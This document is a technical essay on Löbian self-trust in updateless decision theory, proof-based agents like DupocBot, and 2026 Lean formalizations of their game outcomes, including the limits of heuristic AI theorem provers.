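*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and defines trust without referring to proofs. An agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. The paper studies two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT) that maximize expected utility. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, while UDT 1.0 chooses an action separately for each observation, using the probabilities the agent had before observing anything.

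The result follows almost immediately for UDT 1.1. If two policies with the same outward behaviour are worth the same, any policy that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent has planned everything in advance, so it never has to trust a decision it can't predict.

UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice. It knows which round it is in but doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being green, pressing green has an expected value of $10q and pressing red has an expected value of $5(1 − q). It presses red whenever q is below one third, so it may end up with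 only $5, and it could gain by forcing its later choice.

Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such coordination problems don't arise, and that each self-modification fixes the agent's response to only one other observation. Their main argument then compares the options in order:

1. Forcing a later action is worth the same as pretending to force it, given that the later self takes that action anyway.
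2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present and a later action.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if its later self picks its part of the best combination, even though the agent doesn't know which action that is.
4. Because there are no coordination problems, the later self's own decision rule picks the same action.
5. The agent knows that its later self follows this rule, so it expects to do at least as well without the modification.

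The argument never uses the claim that everything the later self proves is true. But Step 3 plays a similar role, and Demski and colleagues assume it rather than derive it. They admit that this step requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how good its later choice will be, which they compare to a chess player knowing how good their next move will be before finding it. They also admit that the argument requires the agent's probabilities to describe themselves in detail, and they call their results preliminary sketches.

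A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, lets the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. The error carries through the remaining steps without growing, so a self-modification can look better by at most ε. For the agent to trust itself fully, ε must shrink towards zero for all self-modifications together as the agent learns. Demski and colleagues hoped to use logical induction for such beliefs, but an updateless agent relies on its early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary.

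### Is the obstacle a misreading of Löb's theorem?

A critic on LessWrong argued that the obstacle does not exist. Whether a proof system is sound depends on what its symbols stand for, which can't be determined within the system. Any agent that acts on its own proofs must already assume they are sound. The critic saw no reason for it not to trust another agent's proofs in the same system, just as people rely on each other's mathematics without first proving that mathematics is sound.

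Demski replied that the critic hadn't described an agent that behaves differently. If the belief in soundness becomes an axiom, the agent has a stronger system that can prove the old one sound but not itself, so the chain of weaker systems returns. If the belief stays outside the axioms, it must affect the agent's decisions in some other way. The critic then proposed that both agents hold the stronger beliefs but accept only proofs in the weaker system. Demski answered that a parent with this restriction still can't prove that it should hand over a task, and that a parent without it is again building a weaker successor.

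They also disagreed about the word "trust". The critic thought that a definition under which an agent fails to trust itself must be wrong. Demski used the word to mean that the parent is willing to let the successor carry out an important task. He later conceded that he had insisted too stubbornly on this definition, and that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had claimed only that Löb's theorem seems to present an obstacle.

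The critic is right that an agent can act on a proof without proving its system sound, as all the agents that cooperate by Löb's theorem do. But the dam controller can build a successor only after proving that the successor is safe, so the critic's belief makes no difference until someone changes that rule. A designer could permit the controller to build any successor that uses T and follows the same rules, including this permission. A reader of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work suggested something similar, and asked whether it would prevent the agents from ever improving their logic. It would, unless the designer also listed the permitted improvements. The permission also wouldn't ensure that any agent ever repairs the motor.

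### Where the prover stands

When the prover is part of the agent, the agent needs the theorems it acts on to be true, but it doesn't need to prove that they are. FairBot, for example, cooperates with its copy without any such proof.

A parent whose successor has an equally strong prover can check any proof the successor shows it. It can also prove particular facts about the successor, such as which rule it follows. But it can't approve all of the successor's future proofs merely because they are proofs in the shared system.

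A stronger prover outside the agent can approve these controllers. Set theory proves that PA is sound, so a designer working in set theory can show that a controller using PA will never overflow the dam, provided that the axioms about the dam are true. This proof extends to every later generation if each controller may build only successors with the same rules. Likewise, a prover that assumes PA's consistency can show that crossing is safe in Troll Bridge. The controllers can't prove the designer's guarantee in PA, and the designer has to assume that set theory is sound.

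## Existing theorem provers put to work on these agents

A proof assistant can check theorems about proof-based agents, such as the theorem that two DupocBots cooperate. Three projects in 2026 used the proof assistant Lean to prove theorems about these agents. Running the agents is much harder, because their searches cover far more strings than any computer can check. A theorem prover can replace the search inside an agent, so that someone can run the agent and see what it does.

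### Three projects in Lean

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A user writes definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small kernel checks every step, as in HOL Light. Lean also accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof, with a warning, so a finished project should contain no uses of "sorry".

A. M. Berns's ModalAgents covers the agents of Barasz and colleagues, including FairBot and PrudentBot. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Colomban Duclaux and colleagues, ModalAgents uses unlimited provability and has no proof lengths or evaluator (a definition of what a program does when it runs). Its theorems therefore describe agents that may search forever, like those in the HOL Light prover and the Haskell program for provability logic.

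*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper from the same group as Duclaux's for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, deals with limited searches. It covers all 45 pairings of nine programs, including each program paired with itself. People wrote the proofs of the outcomes, and Lean checked them. The group then built an automated pipeline that turns an ordinary-language description of a strategy into a theorem about its outcomes, with a proof verified by Lean. When tested on the 45 known outcomes, the pipeline proved 40 without help.

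The third project, by Duclaux and colleagues, is the largest. It covers twelve programs with limited searches and includes the proof system they search in. Such arguments are easy to get wrong, which is one reason to formalize them. Critch and colleagues published an exercise with the wrong answer about whether DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, and Lean has now checked the proof that DIMCID does not.

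### How Lean represents a program that searches for proofs

In this formalization, a program is an expression in a small language called Prog. The language has a construction for returning a fixed action, one for simulating another program, and one for searching for a proof. In slightly simplified notation, DupocBot looks like this:

```
def DupocBot (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k
    (.plays .opp .self C)    -- the statement to prove
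    (.const C)               -- if the search succeeds, cooperate
    (.const D)               -- otherwise, defect
```

The words .opp and .self stand for the two players in the current match, so DupocBot doesn't need a quine to refer to itself. The statements a program can search for proofs of also come from a small language. A statement can express that one program plays a certain action against another, that two programs are identical, or that a statement has a proof of at most k symbols, and these claims can be combined with "not" and "if". A theorem about every opponent covers only the programs in Prog, which are far fewer than all possible programs.

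The evaluator defines what each program plays. Lean normally accepts a function only if it always finishes, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. The evaluator therefore has "fuel", a number that limits how far it goes. A program plays an action if the evaluator reaches that action with some amount of fuel, and adding more fuel never changes the result.

For each search, the evaluator's definition refers to whether a proof of at most k symbols exists, without carrying out the search. Lean can express this condition even when nobody can compute the answer. Duclaux and colleagues note that each search is finite and so could in principle be completed, but call it "computationally impractical". They prove what each program does without running it.

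Defining "a proof of at most k symbols exists" requires a precise measure of length. A proof in the system S is a tree, and each node carries a finite set of formulas. The length counts every symbol at every node, so a formula that appears at ten nodes counts ten times. It also counts the symbols in any term that the proof gives as an example of something that exists. With this measure, only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols, and a proof is never shorter than the statement it proves.

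S can talk only about numbers, so each program and each proof needs a code number. The codes for programs combine numbers with the rule

⟨x, y⟩ = (x + y)² + y.

For instance, ⟨2, 3⟩ is (2 + 3)² + 3 = 28. Decoding 28 starts with the largest square that doesn't exceed it, 25. Its root, 5, is the sum of the two numbers, and the remainder, 3, is the second number, so the first is 2. Repeating this rule turns a whole program into one number. The sentence "P has a proof of at most k symbols" then means that some number below a bound that depends only on k codes such a proof.

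The result for DupocBot against CupodBot is the following theorem:

```
theorem outcome_DupocBot_vs_CupodBot :
  OutcomeSpecA .universal (bot DupocBot) (bot CupodBot)
    (some (.D, .C))
```

The word .universal means that the outcome holds for every k. Other theorems have .eventual, which means that it holds for all k above some threshold. DupocBot's match with CooperateBot shows where such a threshold comes from. The statement "for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k)" is true in every model of S, that is, under every interpretation that makes S's axioms true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, S therefore proves the statement, with a proof of some fixed length N. Putting in a particular k adds only a few symbols, so DupocBot finds the proof once k is somewhat larger than N. The completeness theorem gives no value for N, so the Lean theorem shows that DupocBot eventually cooperates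 but not how large k has to be.

### What the kernel checks and what people must check

The formalization has about 159,000 lines of Lean and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. It took about two months. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, but software agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable language models wrote most of the code. The work divides as follows:

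| Part | Lines | Days with changes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof system, evaluator, and bounded Löb's theorem with one assumption | 23,000 | 4 |
| Proof of that assumption | 96,000 | 5 |
| Outcomes of the 78 pairings | 20,000 | 8 |
| Extension to programs that know only part of each other | 14,000 | 2 |
| Reading guide and audit | 6,000 | 5 |

The assumption, like Critch's, is that S can verify its own proofs with proofs that aren't too long. Proving this assumption took 60% of the code, although an argument on paper usually covers it in a sentence.

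Readers can trust the results without reading all 159,000 lines, because Lean's kernel rejects faulty proofs, including any written by a language model. The theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and none contains a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Apart from Lean itself, readers have to trust ten definitions, including those of the proof system, proof length and the evaluator. They also have to trust Foundation, an existing Lean library that supplies the definition of a proof in arithmetic. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists Shogo Saito and Mashu Noguchi as Foundation's main developers and gives provability logic as an area of expertise for both.

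These definitions matter because Lean can't check whether they match what their author intended. If the evaluator ran the wrong branch after a failed search, the program called DupocBot would cooperate with DefectBot, and Lean would accept a correct proof of this. The theorem would be true, but it would be about a different program from the one people mean by DupocBot.

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a project that has formalized eleven research papers on economics and computation. A language model writes the Lean code, and people check whether the formal statements match those in the papers. Garg considers translating the papers' statements into Lean the main bottleneck and the step where errors are most likely. One model therefore translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original.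 Both may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the code, so a human reader is still needed.

### How Lean records an open outcome

For the nine pairings that remain open, the Lean theorems state what each outcome depends on. The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC needs two conditions. Let G be "CIMCIC proves within k symbols that if it cooperates, so does CupodBot", and let H be "CupodBot proves within k symbols that CIMCIC defects". For large k, Lean verifies three facts:

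- If G holds, both programs cooperate.
- If G fails and H holds, both defect.
- If both fail, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

Each of these has a complete proof, so the file has no gaps even though nobody knows the outcome. When PrudentBot plays CupodBot, PrudentBot defects for large k. CupodBot also defects if it can prove this within k symbols, and otherwise it cooperates.

A faster prover wouldn't necessarily help with these cases. A search would have to go through every proof of up to k symbols to settle one, and the result would hold only for that k. A general answer needs new mathematics about how long the shortest proofs are. Lean could check such an argument once someone found it.

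### Trying to run one

As a first experiment within an open problem, Levine suggests choosing a weak proof system and two simple agents, running a real bounded search, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this with a family of such agents could show how quickly the required k grows with the length of their descriptions. In the same problem, he asks for a formula for the number of symbols in the shortest proof of P, given a k-symbol proof of "if P is provable, then P". A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let a designer calculate a sufficient budget, which the existing theorems don't allow.

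For worlds like Newcomb's problem, much less is needed. The following Lean code is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these projects. It treats the agent's output as an unknown number A, where 1 means taking only the second box and 2 means taking both:

```
def U (A : Nat) : Nat :=
  let box1 := 1000
  let box2 := if A = 2 then 0 else 1000000
  box2 + (if A = 2 then box1 else 0)

theorem one_box (A : Nat) (h : A = 1) : U A = 1000000 := by
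  simp [U, h]

theorem two_boxes (A : Nat) (h : A = 2) : U A = 1000 := by
  simp [U, h]
```

The command simp simplifies a statement. Here it replaces U with its definition and A with the number given in the condition h, then does the arithmetic. Lean couldn't prove that A = 2 implies a payoff of 5,000,000, because the proof would have to work for every A, including 2, where the payoff is 1,000.

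That changes if the code also contains the agent's source:

```
def agent : Nat := 1

theorem spurious (h : agent = 2) : U agent = 5000000 := by
  simp [agent] at h
```

The condition h now simplifies to 1 = 2, which is false, so Lean accepts the theorem. Any other payoff would do as well.

The first block is almost enough for a working agent. A short script could have Lean try to prove each payoff on a list for each action, then return the action with the highest proved payoff. The theorems hold for every A, including whatever the script returns. But computing U 1 and U 2 directly would give the same answer with less effort. And like any agent whose prover has no access to its source code, the script can't recognize a copy of itself that the world program contains in a different form. To recognize such a copy, or to cooperate with another reasoner, the proofs have to cover the script and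 the prover it calls.

### A heuristic prover inside the agent

The provers available for such an agent improved quickly in 2026. Garg reports that by early in the year, language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro could write Lean well enough to verify research papers, each taking a little under a week's use of a $200-a-month subscription. The 159,000 lines on DupocBot and its relatives came later in the year. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that researchers can use lemmas proved by AI without worrying about hallucinations, since Lean verifies the proofs. But all of these provers search heuristically, while the theorems about proof-based agents assume an exhaustive search.

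DupocBot could call one of these provers and cooperate if Lean accepts a proof that its opponent cooperates. It would still be safe from exploitation, because any proof it acts on has passed the same check as before. But it might no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

Let P be "both copies cooperate", and let F(P) mean that the prover finds a proof of P before it gives up. If both copies use the same prover in the same way, one can show from the source code that F(P) implies P. But bounded Löb's theorem requires the stronger premise that P is true if it has *any* proof of at most k symbols. An exhaustive search satisfies this premise because it finds every such proof. With a heuristic prover, one would also have to show that it finds a proof of P whenever there is one of at most k symbols.

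Löb's argument also cannot be repeated with "the heuristic prover finds a proof" in place of "a proof exists". The argument uses the fact that if P and "if P then Q" are both provable, so is Q. A heuristic prover might prove the first two and then run out of time on Q. It might also miss a statement that has a short proof. A designer could have the agent try the steps of Löb's argument first, so that the search succeeds in the cases that matter. The opponent would then need to prove only that this part of the program works, without analysing everything the prover might do later.

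To prove what a theorem prover will find, somebody may have to describe the prover in the formal system and reason about it. The description is short for an exhaustive search, which tries every string of up to k symbols. A prover based on a language model may have billions of numerical parameters, and its next step depends on a long calculation with them. A proof assistant can represent this calculation in principle. But without some general theorem about the model, a proof of what the prover will find may have to follow the whole calculation, which would make it too long for the agent to read.

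Randomness causes a simpler difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's and the player's calls to A() return the same action because A() is deterministic. A prover that makes random choices or stops after a fixed number of seconds may find a proof in one call and fail in the other. Suppose the agent takes both boxes by default. If the prover times out during the prediction but finds a proof during the choice, the predictor leaves the second box empty and the agent takes only that box, so it gets nothing. A designer can prevent this by fixing the random numbers in advance and limiting the number of computing steps instead of the time.

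A heuristic prover can also miss proofs that exist, so a failed search doesn't show that there is no proof. Slepnev's agent with the chicken rule relies on an oracle to find every proof that it won't take some action. With a heuristic prover, the agent might find a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing but miss the proof that it won't take the $10. The chicken rule would not apply, and the agent would take the $5. Slepnev's version without an oracle has the same problem, since its second search must find every proof up to a certain length. If the agent acts on the first proof that favours any action, its choice can depend on the prover's search order. An update to the prover could then change the agent's choice even if the world and the decision rule stayed the same.

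*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) models a proof attempt as a series of decisions. At each step, the prover receives the remaining goals and any error messages from the proof assistant, and chooses what to try next. The paper defines a statement's "provability" as the probability that the best possible strategy completes a proof within B steps. A given prover's probability of doing so may be much lower.

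If the prover always takes the step with the highest score, and each score is within ε of the step's true chance of leading to a proof, then its chance of success is at most 2Bε below the best possible, where B is the number of steps. Small scoring errors can therefore add up over a long proof. With 50 steps and an ε of 0.005, the bound is 0.5, so a statement that the best strategy would prove 90% of the time might have only a 40% chance with this prover.

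Sonoda and colleagues attribute the recent success of these provers to the kind of statements people give them. Most real theorems resemble others in existing libraries, so a model can learn which steps tend to work, even though proof search in general remains as hard as ever. This explanation is less reassuring for agents that read each other's code, because an opponent might choose a program whose behaviour is easy to describe but unusually hard for a particular prover to verify. Sonoda and colleagues don't claim that their favourable results extend to such worst cases.

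### The objection from program analysis

Some critics think that the literature on proof-based agents exaggerates the difficulty of reasoning about programs. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Yet people routinely prove such properties of particular programs. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library for this purpose, an open-source framework for theorems in computer science and for verified code. A designer can also choose a program that is easy to analyse, so it doesn't matter much if other programs are impossible to analyse.

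A proof that a dam controller prevents overflows can divide the possible water levels into ten bands, with an overflow in band 10. Suppose that the water never rises by more than one band an hour, and that the controller opens every gate in bands 8 and 9, which lowers the water by at least one band an hour. Water that starts below band 8 can reach band 8 but must then fall. Checking ten bands therefore shows that the dam never overflows, although the water level can take infinitely many values. Similarly, the controller can safely replace its sorting routine with a faster one after proving that both return the same list for every input.

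Neither proof involves what the controller can prove. If the controller changes a gate only after proving, in a system T, that the new setting is good, then an analyst using a stronger system that proves T sound can conclude that every such setting is good. The Lean work uses the same method. Lean proves that S is sound, and therefore that no opponent exploits DupocBot, whatever DupocBot's search finds.

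Duclaux and his colleagues used ordinary mathematics to settle 69 of 78 pairings, even though many of the programs in them search for proofs about each other or about themselves. Anyone who only wants to analyse such an agent from outside can therefore often do so, despite the self-reference.

It doesn't help an agent that must do the analysis itself, in its own proof system and within its own budget. If the controller must prove in T that every setting a successor proves good in T is actually good, Löb's theorem is an obstacle, however simple the successor's code is. DupocBot has a similar problem when it needs to prove that another program's search failed, because the proof may be too long for it to find.

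Programmers often deal with undecidability by using a restricted language in which an algorithm can answer every question of interest. Provability logic is such a language, and its algorithm can determine what any two modal agents do against each other. But Löb's theorem is one of the logic's axioms, so the agents are still limited in what they can prove about their own proofs, even though their behaviour is decidable.
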